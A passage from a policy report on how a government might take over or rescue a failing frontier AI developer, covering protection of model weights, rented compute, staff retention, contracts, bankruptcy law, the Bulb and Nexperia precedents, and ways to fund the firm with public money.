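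- Systems that use the weights sit in a "weight enclave", a closed network inside a single building, with no connection to the internet.
- Only software that the developer has tested and signed can run there.
- Hardware limits how much data can leave the enclave each second, and anything larger has to travel on encrypted physical media.
- Critical operations on the weights need two people's approval, and staff with the closest access go through the strictest vetting.

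The cap on outgoing data is the most unusual of these controls because it works even if nobody notices the attack. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, a thief cannot have taken more than that, whatever his method. With a cap of 10 gigabytes a day, stealing the example firm's flagship model would take 200 days.

A model that serves the public sends out far more than that. Suppose the example firm earns its $30 billion by selling output at $10 per million tokens, and each token takes up about 4 bytes. It would send customers 12,000 terabytes a year, or about 16 copies of the flagship every day. A cap on outgoing data that was high enough to serve customers would therefore not stop a thief from sending out a copy. Spreading the service over 20 data centres would cut each site's traffic to one copy's worth every 29 hours, but the firm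 would then have 20 copies to guard.

Text compresses much better than weights do, so a developer could compress its answers and set a tighter cap. Even with a tenfold reduction, the example firm would still send out more data each day than one copy of the weights contains. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also suggests a layered system, in which the strongest model only gives very short answers to questions from a weaker one, which then writes the full text for the customer. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their cap assumes a model much larger than the output it has to send. They designed the cap mainly for a developer that uses its best models internally to automate research.

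The timetable is the main obstacle for a government taking over a developer. The draft is meant to make level 5 possible by 2028 or 2029, and according to the draft, nobody can add the buildings, chips and vetting at short notice. Current AI chips don't meet the requirements, partly because their makers' security plans don't cover physical attacks. A developer at level 3 would therefore stay there for some time after a takeover, however much the government was willing to spend.

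### How quickly weights lose their value

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January. On the index used for the estimate, which combines many tests, the average gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. On that estimate, if a government took six months to buy the example firm, free models would probably match the firm's flagship model before the deal closed.

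Open models may lag further behind than public tests suggest. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and found that the public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two, which would put the lag nearer eight months. Matching a model's test scores also doesn't win over its customers, who pay for reliability, support and software that already works with their systems. The flagship model would therefore keep some of its value for as long as the firm around it kept running. Its weights would lose value much faster if sold on their own, unlike a factory, which loses value over decades.

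In cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag between open-weight and frontier models at six to seven months as of October 2026. The misuse risk from releasing the weights of highly cyber-capable models lasts longer. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes it as persistent and irreversible.

The extra harm from a leak shrinks over time, because attackers gain less from a stolen model once they can download an equally capable one. AISI points out that the gap between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare. A leak would shorten that time. The weights therefore need the tightest protection in the first months, when a failing developer is also most likely to be losing its security staff.

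A government that writes off an old model as worthless still has to guard it, because the model stays dangerous after it stops earning money. Spent nuclear fuel is the closest physical comparison, although unlike a retired model it is heavy, radioactive and hard to use.

### Computers that belong to someone else

Compute is the part of a developer most like a factory, because officials can visit a data centre, count the machines and post guards, and nobody can copy a chip or move a hall full of them overnight. But the machines usually belong to another company.

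*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026), a polemical paper on the industry's economics, describes two blocs as of March 2026, with Microsoft's Azure cloud backing OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's clouds backing Anthropic. In practice the blocs overlap. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analysis of Microsoft's business, reports that OpenAI agreed in 2025 to run services on Google's cloud. In February 2026, OpenAI also planned to buy 2 gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's AI chip, and Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI.

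A developer may rely on buildings and chips that several other companies own or lease. At OpenAI's best-known site, in Abilene, Texas, Crusoe developed the data centre, Oracle leased it and supplied the chips, and OpenAI pays Oracle for the computing. Anthropic trains models at an Indiana complex that Amazon built and filled with Trainium chips. If a government bought either developer, it would acquire the right to keep using these machines for as long as it kept paying for the computing.

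For the example firm, those bills come to $42 billion a year, or $3.5 billion a month. A government that bought the firm for $45 billion would spend nearly as much again on rent in the first year. It might still own no chips after that, whereas the buyer of a company that runs factories or reactors usually gets the machinery too.

Officials would need to find out who owns each group of machines the developer uses, when the lease ends, whether the supplier can cancel if the developer changes hands, and who has lent against the equipment. Some cloud firms, including CoreWeave, have pledged their chips as security for loans. If such a firm defaulted, its lenders could claim the machines, and the developer's new owner, like the firm's other customers, would have to ask them to honour its contract.

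The state could buy machines directly from the cloud firms, but the machines might not suit the models it wanted to run. Developers tune their software to a particular maker's chips, so a model that runs well on Nvidia's may need months of engineering before it runs as cheaply on Amazon's or Google's. Training and inference also have different hardware requirements, and Grogan notes that Amazon has designed a separate chip for each.

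One advantage of rented computers is that a government can negotiate with a few large, solvent suppliers. Microsoft, Amazon and Google can keep a service running through a change of owner, or switch it off. But they can't store unused computing time for later, the way a carmaker stockpiles parts.

### Staff who can resign

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. Within three days, employees had organised a threat to join Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. More than 700 of roughly 770 signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him. He returned within the week, and most of the board members left. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him, but it was of little use once almost everyone who could build the models was ready to leave.

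That was an extreme case. The employees had a popular leader to support and a rich company ready to hire them all, and they only threatened to leave. A government takeover might divide the staff instead, particularly if it came with secure funding.

jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, argues that a takeover would gain less than it seems, because the most valuable people can leave. The author, who says he spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier developer, points out that the state can seize files and machines but not tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people have never written down. Nobody has a reliable recipe for a frontier model. Researchers rely on a sense of which experiments to trust, and they work best in teams that took years to form. California law lets them move to a rival at will, and many are already rich enough not to need the job.

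In his account of what would follow, the government orders a developer to remove a model's refusals. The staff comply, but they stop working late and start documenting everything to protect themselves, so the job takes twice as long. Three or four senior people leave within a month. Managers reorganise the teams to cover the gaps, which slows everyone else, and investors begin to worry about political risk. The government rescues the company in return for board seats and more classified work, which adds more procedures. It ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind its rivals.

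The scenario is invented, as jhallard makes clear, and some of the real evidence he cites is now dated. He notes that Meta hired leading researchers with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars and, when he wrote, still hadn't rejoined the leaders. On Epoch AI's index, Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, scored 155.1, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, scored 155.3. Money and a new team apparently brought Meta close to the leaders, though the margins of error are wide and the company already had vast computing resources.

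Retention payments could therefore keep some staff. If the example firm offered its 100 most important researchers $20 million each, it would spend $2 billion, a third of its cash. The state could fund such payments more easily, but it would have to explain to voters why it was giving millions of dollars each to researchers at a failed company.

jhallard also gives the best argument against his own case. Developers are trying to automate their research, and if they succeed, they will depend on fewer people. A company that relies on 200 irreplaceable researchers can resist pressure, he suggests, but one run by 15 executives overseeing automated systems would look more like an ordinary defence contractor, which governments know how to handle. He doesn't claim to know how soon that might happen.

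Departing employees also take knowledge to rivals. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the earlier security levels to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems. It identifies 44 ways for an attacker to obtain them and proposes five levels of protection. A developer can lock away the file that contains its weights, but insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and a short conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal one.

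How much the departures matter depends on the government's aim. If it wants to keep its country at the front of AI research, losing the researchers could defeat the purpose of the takeover. If it mainly wants to stop a dangerous model from spreading, it can do without most of them but needs the security engineers and the people who control the encryption keys. The two aims can conflict because stricter vetting would shut out some researchers. jhallard notes that a meaningful share of developers' staff hold work visas or dual citizenship.

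Officials need to know early which people the work depends on and what would persuade them to stay. An AI researcher in San Francisco may have several other employers within walking distance, whereas a nuclear plant's engineers have few nearby. Nuclear plants and factories also depend on experienced staff, but a reactor comes with operating manuals, licensed procedures and, often, sister plants that can lend trained operators.

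### Contracts and other companies' rights

A developer's contracts can give outsiders lasting rights in its models, and Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI is the most important example. Microsoft (2026) set out the current terms in *The next phase of the Microsoft-OpenAI partnership*, published in April:

- Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's intellectual property for models and products through 2032. The licence is no longer exclusive.
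- OpenAI's products appear first on Azure, unless Microsoft cannot support what they need and chooses not to. OpenAI may now serve all its products through any cloud provider.
- OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own.
- Microsoft remains a major shareholder.

A government that bought OpenAI would also take on these obligations. It couldn't make the models exclusive to the state without buying out Microsoft's licence or overriding it by law. Bankruptcy might not end the licence either, since US law often lets licensees of intellectual property keep their rights. Ordering OpenAI alone to withdraw a dangerous model might not be enough, because Microsoft may hold its own copies of the weights. The published terms don't specify whether it does, or what it may do with them if OpenAI closes, so officials would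 have to read the full contract.

The change to non-exclusive terms makes OpenAI easier to rescue in one respect, because a new owner could move the service to another cloud if Microsoft objected to the takeover. It also means officials have to deal with more companies. Directions on Microsoft reports that Amazon's cloud is the exclusive outside distributor of OpenAI's Frontier, a platform for building and managing AI agents. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute that deal but took no legal action. Each extra cloud may also put more copies of the weights in data centres that the developer does not run.

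Other contracts govern the training data. Chafetz and colleagues explain that companies often train on customers' data or on licensed collections, with limits on further use. Neither bankruptcy nor a purchase by the state gives a company rights it lacked before. Customer records also raise privacy problems. If a licence or a privacy promise prevents the developer from passing on its data, the new owner may be able to run the current model but not train the next one.

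A carmaker's supply contracts matter mostly because production stops without parts. An AI developer's service can stop too if it loses a contract, but some of its contracts also give another company a claim on the product itself, as if a parts supplier had the right to build the carmaker's whole range until 2032.

### Nexperia and the limits of legal control

A government that controls a company's head office may not control the rest of the company, even when all the important assets are physical. The Dutch government learned this with Nexperia, a Nijmegen chipmaker whose simple chips carmakers use in huge numbers. The Chinese company Wingtech bought Nexperia in 2019 for more than 30 billion yuan (about $4.3 billion).

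At the end of September 2025, the Dutch economics ministry froze Nexperia's assets because of national-security concerns, according to Yicai Global's *Wingtech's Shares Fall After Chinese Firm Loses Dutch Court Case*. In October, acting separately from the ministry, an Amsterdam court that handles company disputes suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, Wingtech's founder. It appointed a temporary director and put all but one of the company's shares under an administrator. The court left the owner that share so that the owner could attend meetings and see company information, according to Rechtspraak, the Dutch judiciary's website.

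The people now running the head office formally controlled the whole group, but that same month the Chinese subsidiaries stopped obeying them. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* (2026) reports that Nexperia accused the subsidiaries of refusing to pay for wafers, the discs that manufacturers cut into chips, and of opening unauthorised bank accounts. Nexperia made most of its wafers in Europe but sent many of them to a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, for cutting and packaging. China restricted exports from the plant, the head office stopped sending it wafers, and carmakers around the world ran short of chips. *Europe's chip crisis* (2026), an overview by the law firm CMS, traces the shortage to the Dutch intervention and the breakdown in relations that followed.

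The ministry suspended its order in November 2025, but the company remained divided. Vimal's *Dutch court orders Nexperia probe* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the court ordered an investigation into how Nexperia had been run and kept its own measures in force. ClickOrlando's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* (2026) quotes a lawyer for Nexperia accusing its owners of putting other interests ahead of the company's, while Wingtech complained that the court had not restored its rights as a shareholder.

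The dispute then spread to Chinese courts, and in August 2026 one in Dongguan froze the group's shares in five Chinese subsidiaries until August 2029. This blocks any sale or restructuring of those businesses unless the court lifts the freeze. Nexperia says it has no control over the subsidiaries. The Chinese business has been approving local wafer suppliers, so it may soon be able to operate without Europe. In November, Nexperia sued Wingtech and three other defendants for $2 billion in damages, alleging that they had built a rival supply chain, according to *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (Li, 2026).

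A partition looks increasingly likely. According to Wingtech's account in *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*, from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, the court-appointed managers planned for Wingtech to keep the Chinese operations and for outside investors to take a majority of the rest. Wingtech rejected the plan and called it expropriation. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the court-appointed officials are looking for investors but deny planning to divide the company. In mid-November the court placed new restrictions on Wingtech's dealings with Nexperia, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). More than a year after the intervention, no settlement was in place.

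A frontier developer with offices or data centres abroad could split as Nexperia did, and faster. Nexperia's European side was short of packaging and its Chinese side was short of wafers, so both had a reason to negotiate, and the Chinese business has spent about a year trying to make up its shortage. A foreign office that broke away with a copy of a developer's weights could have the model running on any suitable machines within hours. The head office would still have its own copy, so neither side would need the other until one of them wanted a better model.

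The developer's head office would also have tools that Nexperia lacked. It could cancel the foreign office's passwords, stop sending updates and ask the cloud supplier to switch off the machines. If the weights were encrypted and only worked on approved chips, as the level 5 draft proposes, the breakaway office might be unable to use its copy. But the developer would have to set up these protections before the dispute began, and the foreign government might order the data centre's owner to keep the machines on.

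### The differences from physical industry

| Asset | What officials must find out | What the state can obtain | What may slip away | Main difference from physical industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Weights** | Every version and known copy; who has access and who holds the keys | The company's copies and its legal rights in them | Secret copies, and most of the commercial value within months | Stolen fuel or machinery leaves a gap that inspectors can find; a copied file does not |
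| **Computers** | Who owns, leases and has lent against each group of machines; which software they suit | Rights to use rented machines; ownership only if it buys them separately | Access, if a lease ends, a supplier cancels or lenders claim the machines | A factory or reactor usually comes with its equipment |
| **Staff** | Who has essential skills, and who guards the models | Employment contracts, and the chance to offer better pay | People, unwritten knowledge and working teams | A reactor has manuals and licensed procedures; frontier research has no reliable recipe |
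| **Contracts** | Who has rights in the models and data; who can leave after a change of owner | The company's rights, along with its obligations | Customers, data and exclusive control of the models | A parts supplier can stop production but rarely has rights in the finished product |
| **Foreign operations** | Which sites hold weights, and whose orders their managers will follow | Shares in the foreign subsidiaries | Practical control, as happened at Nexperia | Half a chip supply chain needs the other half; a copied model can run without the head office |

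## Keeping models secure and services running in the first weeks

A government has to act before it has a full inventory. Reading every contract and tracing every copy of the weights may take months, but a thief could copy the example firm's flagship model in half an hour. In the first thirty days, officials need to guard the models and keep useful services running without spending the money they will need for a longer-term solution.

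### The first thirty days

Managers should take the first four steps in the table before the public announcement, or within hours of it. Once the news is out, employees start to look for other jobs and outsiders learn that the firm is weak.

| When | Step | Who could order it | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Pay security and safety staff | Managers; a bankruptcy court, for wages already owed; a government lender, as a loan condition | People who hold encryption keys resign, or night shifts go unfilled |
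| Day 1 | Keep cloud accounts open | Managers, by paying; a court, by enforcing the contracts; the government, by guaranteeing the bills | A supplier demands cash in advance or cuts the firm's quota of machines |
| Day 1 | Restrict and log access to the weights | The head of security; a court-appointed administrator; a government lender | The logs have gaps, or the list of people with access doesn't shrink |
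| Day 1 | Forbid unapproved transfers | The board; a court; export-control officials, for transfers abroad | A foreign office won't confirm which copies it holds |
| Days 2–7 | Keep misuse monitoring and incident reporting going | Managers; a regulator, if the law gives it the power | Suspicious accounts wait longer for review, or reports stop while traffic continues |
| By day 10 | Decide whether training continues | Managers, with their lenders' agreement; a court; the government, through funding or a safety order | Training bills keep arriving after a pause |

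US bankruptcy law can make it hard to pay key staff. It gives priority to wages owed from before the filing, but only up to about $17,000 a person, which a security engineer on $1 million a year earns in about six days. The firm should run its payroll just before it files, or ask the court for permission to pay more. The law also restricts retention bonuses for senior managers, who generally qualify only once they have a genuine offer from another employer. This restriction may apply to the head of security.

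The cloud bill is far larger, at $3.5 billion a month for the example firm, and the supplier may also be in financial trouble. Horowitz reports that yields on some bonds issued by the cloud firm CoreWeave approached 18% in November 2026, a sign that lenders doubted it would repay them. Moving the models to a stronger supplier would reduce the risk of the supplier failing, but it would also create another copy to guard.

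The head of security would let only the people who run or protect the service open the model's weights, and would require two of them to approve any export. A copy of the logs should go to somebody outside the firm, so that an insider with full permissions can't erase the evidence. Lenders and potential buyers will ask to inspect the model, since it is the firm's main asset, and they can test it through the ordinary service without receiving the weights.

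Export controls can quickly stop transfers abroad, but they may also interrupt service. In June 2026 the US government imposed export restrictions on Anthropic over possible vulnerabilities in its Fable model, and the company temporarily suspended access to the model, according to Inc. Russia, citing The Information.

If the monitoring team falls behind, managers can shrink the service until the team catches up, for example by switching off the riskiest features or serving only established business customers.

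Pausing training is the safer default, and managers who want an exception should have to justify it. Training costs the example firm about $66 million a day, so taking ten days to decide whether to pause costs about $660 million. Engineers can later resume from a saved intermediate version if they still have the machines. Continuing might make sense if the model is nearly finished and would attract a buyer, but the public would then be paying for a more capable model just as the people who should test it are leaving.

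### Three levels of operation

The cost of maintaining the firm depends largely on whether it keeps training new models. The example firm could continue as before, serve customers without training new models, or shut the service and only guard the files. The table uses an assumed cost of $400 million a year for guarding the files. That might pay for 300 security staff at $1 million each, with $100 million left for storage and buildings.

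| Example firm (invented) | Revenue a month | Costs a month | Result a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operation | $2.5bn | $4.5bn | Loses $2bn |
| Service without training | $2.5bn | $2.5bn | Breaks even at first |
| Custody only | None | $0.03bn | Loses $0.03bn |

One month of full operation costs as much as five years of custody. But custody destroys most of the business, because customers leave at once and free models may catch up with the developer's flagship model within months. Custody suits a model that is too dangerous to run, or a firm that nobody wants to buy.

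A firm that keeps its services running but stops training breaks even only while its customers stay. If revenue fell by 3% a month as the models aged, and costs didn't fall with it, the firm would lose about $0.4 billion over the first three months, compared with $6 billion under full operation. Continuing to train would have to raise the eventual sale price by at least $5.6 billion to be worth the money. By the sixth month without training, the firm would be losing about $0.4 billion a month, so this arrangement could last through a sale process but not for years.

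### What Chapter 11 supplies

Breaking even depends on getting out of the training contracts, and a US developer would probably have to file for Chapter 11 to do so. Filing immediately triggers an automatic stay, which bars creditors from suing the company, seizing its assets or collecting old debts without the court's permission. Suppliers generally can't cancel a contract just because the customer has filed for bankruptcy or owes them for earlier months, but they can insist on payment for anything new. If the example firm filed with one month's computing unpaid, it could put off that $3.5 billion but would still have to pay for the next month. It could also reject contracts it no longer wanted, such as those for training computers, and the suppliers could then claim damages.

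The stay doesn't stop a government from enforcing safety laws. A regulator with the power to take a model offline could still do so, but it would need the court's permission to collect a fine.

Existing managers normally remain in charge, and the court approves unusual transactions such as the sale of a major asset. This helps in the first weeks because they know where copies of the models are and who holds the keys. But their decisions may also have caused the trouble. A court can replace them with a trustee, but usually only for fraud, serious mismanagement or a similar reason.

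Chapter 11 also makes borrowing easier. The court can rank a new loan ahead of existing unsecured debts, and even ahead of secured ones if the old lenders remain adequately protected. The example firm owes its lenders $20 billion. If its assets are worth $45 billion, a new $2 billion loan hardly endangers those lenders. If the assets are worth only $15 billion, every dollar ranked ahead of the old lenders reduces what they recover, so they would fight the loan.

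Lenders in these cases usually set a budget and deadlines. A government that lent the $2 billion could also require a minimum security team, daily access logs and a ban on transferring weights. These conditions would be hard to enforce, because lenders normally respond to a breach by stopping the loan, which here could leave the models unguarded. The loan agreement would work better if it let an official take over the security budget after a breach.

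Chapter 11 may not preserve everything the firm needs to run its service. Lawyers at Morgan Lewis point out that a bankrupt company often can't transfer a non-exclusive licence to someone else's intellectual property without the owner's consent. Some US appeals courts don't even let the company keep the licence for its own use without that consent, including those covering California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, and Delaware, where many large companies file for bankruptcy. A developer could therefore lose licensed data or software.

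### What Chapter 11 leaves out

Chapter 11 creates no duty to protect the public from a model. Managers must preserve the company's value for its creditors, which at first gives them a good reason to guard the weights, since a leaked model would sell for much less. That reason disappears once free models have caught up. Creditors would then gain nothing by spending $33 million a month to guard weights that nobody wanted to buy, even if those weights could still help someone plan an attack.

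The closest precedent is a toxic-waste case that the Supreme Court decided in 1986, *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection*. The trustee of a bankrupt waste-oil company wanted to abandon contaminated property because cleaning it up would cost more than it was worth. At one site, abandoning the property had meant ending the security measures that kept the public out. The court ruled that a trustee can't abandon property in violation of a law that protects public health or safety from identified hazards. The principle would suit a dangerous model, but it depends on another law that identifies the hazard, so a legislature would first have to decide which model weights needed guarding after their owner failed.

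Chapter 11 also does not guarantee that customers keep their service. A company with a licence to the weights, such as Microsoft, may keep its rights, but Baker Donelson explains that a customer that only buys access to a model may not. Most customers only buy access, including any hospital that sends its questions to the developer's computers.

### Could an AI vendor be a utility or a critical vendor?

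US bankruptcy law has special rules for suppliers that a business can't do without. Law360's *If Your AI Vendor Goes Bankrupt* (2026) raises the possibility that AI vendors could count as utilities or critical vendors. Either status would matter mainly when the vendor's customer goes bankrupt, so neither would oblige a failed developer to keep serving the public.

A utility can't cut off a bankrupt customer merely because of unpaid old bills. In Chapter 11, it has to keep supplying the customer for up to thirty days while the customer arranges a deposit or other security for future payments. The law doesn't define a utility, but courts have tended to ask whether the customer could easily find a substitute. A bank that had built its fraud checks around one model might therefore have a better case for treating the developer as a utility than a retailer that used a chatbot to draft advertisements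 and could switch developers in an afternoon.

If a court ruled that a failed developer's cloud supplier was a utility, the developer would have at most a month to find the money. No settled rule determines whether a cloud supplier counts as one. The developer could argue that it has tuned its software to one maker's chips and can't move within thirty days. The supplier would reply that several companies rent out similar machines and that the developer chose this one in a negotiated contract.

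A bankrupt company can ask the court to grant an essential supplier critical-vendor status, which lets the company pay that supplier's old bills in full, ahead of other creditors, so that the supplier keeps delivering. The Credit Research Foundation's presentation *Mission Critical Vendor* (2025) notes that no provision of the bankruptcy code expressly authorises this. Judges developed the practice from a "doctrine of necessity" and their general powers, and companies often use it for foreign suppliers.

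Paying the example firm's cloud suppliers their $3.5 billion would use up more than half of its cash, and a court might well refuse to allow it. In 2004 a federal appeals court ruled against about $300 million of such payments by the retailer Kmart, because nobody had shown that the suppliers would otherwise have stopped deliveries. The judges said that suppliers with long-term contracts have to keep delivering as long as the customer pays for new goods. Large cloud suppliers usually have such contracts.

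### Special administration and the rescue of Bulb

As an MP noted at a UK Parliament hearing, the British government first used special administration for an energy supplier in November 2021. The supplier, Bulb Energy, had 1.5 million customers and had run out of money. The Energy Act 2011 required Bulb's administrators to keep supplying energy at the lowest practicable cost until someone could rescue the company or take over its customers.

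The regulator, Ofgem, normally moves a failed supplier's customers straight to a rival. Officials thought Bulb was too large for that, because the market couldn't absorb more than a million households at once. They expected special administration to cost £1 billion after recoveries, compared with up to £1.3 billion for the alternatives, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into Bulb Energy* (2023).

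Ofgem asked for ministerial consent on 19 November, and the business secretary replied the next day (Kwarteng (2021), in *Bulb Energy Limited*). The High Court made the order on 24 November. Officials could move this fast because they had rehearsed such a failure between 2018 and 2020 and written a handbook with model court papers. Ofgem had also hired an insolvency adviser in advance.

Three administrators from the advisory firm Teneo took over the company. They answered to the court, but the government controlled the money, initially a loan facility of up to £1.7 billion. The government also made the most expensive policy decision, instructing the administrators to buy energy one day ahead instead of fixing prices in advance. Ofgem recommended fixing at least some prices. Prices happened to fall, and the policy saved an estimated £241 million, but taxpayers would have borne the cost if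 prices had risen. The handbook had no guidance on how to buy energy.

Finding a buyer for Bulb took ten months. The sale advisers contacted 77 companies and investors, and only Octopus Energy made a final bid. On 20 December 2022, a legal transfer scheme moved Bulb's licence, customers and some of its debts into a new company, which Octopus bought immediately. Octopus paid £113 million for the customers. The government put in £160 million to cover liabilities, lent £1.06 billion and paid for the customers' energy until the end of March. In return, Octopus had to keep the new company's money separate from the rest of its business until it had repaid the government.

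In January 2023, the National Audit Office put the gross cost of rescuing Bulb at £3.02 billion, including later energy purchases. The official forecast two months earlier was £6.49 billion, and the estimate fell mostly because energy got cheaper. Stone's *Octopus wraps up Bulb acquisition with £3bn payment to government* reports that Octopus eventually paid the government more than £3 billion and that the state made a £1.5 billion profit on the rescue. NotLtd's *UK Government nets £1.5bn profit from Octopus-Bulb deal, closing the bailout chapter* dates the final payment to 30 September 2024.

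The profit is hard to reconcile with the auditors' estimate, since a repayment of £3 billion would only roughly cover spending of £3.02 billion. The profit figure may count only the arrangements made with Octopus and leave out the £1.09 billion spent running Bulb before the sale. Taxpayers seem to have recovered most or all of their money, but they took a large risk on energy prices.

### What an AI version would need

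The overriding objective of Bulb's administrators was to keep the service going. An AI law would have to put the security of the models first and essential services second, because the two can conflict. If the monitoring team walked out, an administrator whose first duty was to maintain service might keep a dangerous model online.

Transferring customers would also be harder. Bulb's customers got the same gas after moving to Octopus, but a hospital's software may behave differently with a new model. The law would therefore need to identify essential users and fund the old model long enough for them to test a replacement. It would also need to let the administrator keep cloud contracts and licences without asking every supplier for consent.

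The Bulb procedure let the government recover any shortfall from other energy suppliers, who could pass the cost on to households. A similar levy on AI developers would fall on only a few companies, some of which might be losing money. Including the large cloud firms would spread the cost.

Preparation would matter as much as the law. Officials would need administrators who had already passed security vetting, and engineers who could take over the controls. They should also decide in advance when to stop training, to avoid repeating the gap in the Bulb handbook. An independent official could represent public safety when creditors wanted to sell. US law already has a comparable role for customer data, the consumer privacy ombudsman, which ABI's *BAPCPA 20 Years Later* traces to a 2005 reform. The ombudsman can only advise the court, but a safety official would need the power to block a transfer.

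No country appears to have an insolvency law written for AI developers. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, contains some useful provisions. Large developers would have to register with the Commerce Department and renew their registration whenever a frontier model changed owner. A developer would have 72 hours to report a theft of weights once it had good reason to believe one had occurred. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the order would also bind whoever took over the developer.

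These rules depend on the developer still functioning. A firm whose security staff have left may never discover the theft it is supposed to report, and a fine of up to $1 million a day would have little effect on a company that already can't pay its creditors. The bill defines a developer as a company that has trained or started training a frontier model, so a buyer that only acquired the weights might escape the reporting duties. Emergency orders would cover developing, deploying and internally using a model, but the bill doesn't list storing one. The secretary might therefore have no power over a bankrupt firm that had switched everything off and left the weights poorly guarded.

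The FRONTIER Act's rules on registration, audits and incident reports provide no money for guarding a failed firm's models. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises how little the bill does to set up the office that would administer them. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists the bill as pending in a House committee.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would let senior officials immediately halt a developer's dangerous activities and order specific protections. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did ask, the order would stay in force for a limited time while the court decided. Such an order could protect a developer's models in the first few days, while officials prepared the insolvency case. Even after years of preparation,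 Ofgem took five days to get from its request for consent to a court order for Bulb.

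## Putting in public money and setting its terms

An emergency order can protect a developer's models for a few days, but somebody has to pay to keep the firm running in the months that follow. A government could cover the example firm's $24 billion annual shortfall in several ways. The method it chooses determines who bears any losses, who shares in a recovery and how much say the state gets over the firm.

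### Six ways to provide the money

| Instrument | What the state risks | What it can gain | What control it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Guarantee** of private loans | The guaranteed debt, if the firm defaults | A fee | Conditions in the guarantee |
| **Loan** | The sum lent, less whatever the firm's assets would repay | Interest, and repayment ahead of shareholders | Covenants, which are promises in the loan agreement, such as a limit on new debt |
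| **Preferred shares** | The whole sum, since creditors come first | A fixed dividend, and payment ahead of ordinary shareholders | Usually no votes, but often vetoes and a right to convert into ordinary shares |
| **Ordinary shares** | The whole sum, last in line | A portion of all future value | Votes in proportion, unless the deal removes them |
| **Warrants** | Little beyond the help it gave in exchange | The right to buy shares later at a price fixed now | None until it buys the shares |
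| **Advance purchase** of services | Payment for anything the firm fails to deliver | AI services, perhaps at a discount | Contract terms covering those services |

A guarantee can be expensive even though no money leaves the treasury at first. Suppose the state guarantees $24 billion of new private loans to the example firm, the firm has a one-in-four chance of defaulting, and the lenders would recover half their money in a default. The guarantee then has an expected cost of $3 billion. A 2% fee would bring in only $480 million, so the firm would receive a subsidy of about $2.5 billion.

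A loan suits a short funding gap better than a long one. If the example firm is worth $45 billion and already owes $20 billion to secured lenders, its assets would cover a $24 billion loan that ranked behind them, with $1 billion to spare. If the firm's value fell by more than about 2%, its assets would no longer cover the state's loan in full. Preferred shares put less strain on the firm, because it can usually postpone dividends but not interest.

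Warrants let the public benefit from a recovery without owning shares during the crisis. The US government received warrants with its bailout loans to Chrysler in 1980 and sold them at a profit in 1983, according to Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*. The example firm could give the state warrants to buy 10% of its shares at a price that values all its shares at $36 billion. If their total value later rose to $100 billion, the state could pay $3.6 billion for shares worth $10 billion. If it fell, the state would not buy them.

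If the state buys services in advance, only part of the payment helps cover the firm's shortfall, because the firm must spend the rest on delivering those services. The example firm spends $18 billion on inference to earn $30 billion, so delivering another $24 billion of service would cost it about $14 billion in computing, leaving roughly $10 billion for the shortfall. The state would also need enough real work for the models to justify a purchase equal to four-fifths of the firm's annual sales.

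Governments often combine the instruments. In 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of convertible preferred shares in the rare-earths company MP Materials and received a ten-year warrant, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The department also promised a minimum price for some of the company's output and agreed to buy its magnets.

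### What $24 billion would buy

When the state buys new shares, its stake depends on what the existing shares were worth before its money arrived:

*state's stake = new money ÷ (value of existing shares + new money)*

If the example firm's existing shares are worth $36 billion, the state's $24 billion buys 40% of the firm (24 ÷ 60). If they are worth $12 billion, it buys 67% (24 ÷ 36). Assuming each share carries a vote, the valuation therefore determines who controls the firm as well as the price.

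Debt magnifies any disagreement about the value of the business, because shareholders own only what remains after the $20 billion owed to lenders.

| Value of the business before the rescue | Value of existing shares | State's stake for $24bn |
|---|---|---|
| $56bn | $36bn | 40% |
| $45bn | $25bn | 49% |
| $32bn | $12bn | 67% |
| $15bn | Nothing | 100%, and the state still overpays |

From the first row to the third, the estimated value of the business falls by 43%, but the value of the shares falls by two-thirds. Two honest valuers could easily differ by that much over a company whose sales might double or stall.

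The owners and officials are also unlikely to be neutral about the firm's value. The owners would cite the price investors paid in the last funding round, even if customers had since left. Officials would cite what the assets would fetch today, as Scherer advises, although a hurried sale usually brings a poor price. If the state used its position as the only willing investor to demand the whole firm, it might get a bargain, but other developers would then wait until they had almost run out of cash before asking for help.

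The new money also raises the firm's value only temporarily, because the firm spends it all within a year. A 40% stake will still be worth $24 billion at the end of that year only if the firm's new models have added as much value as they cost to train.

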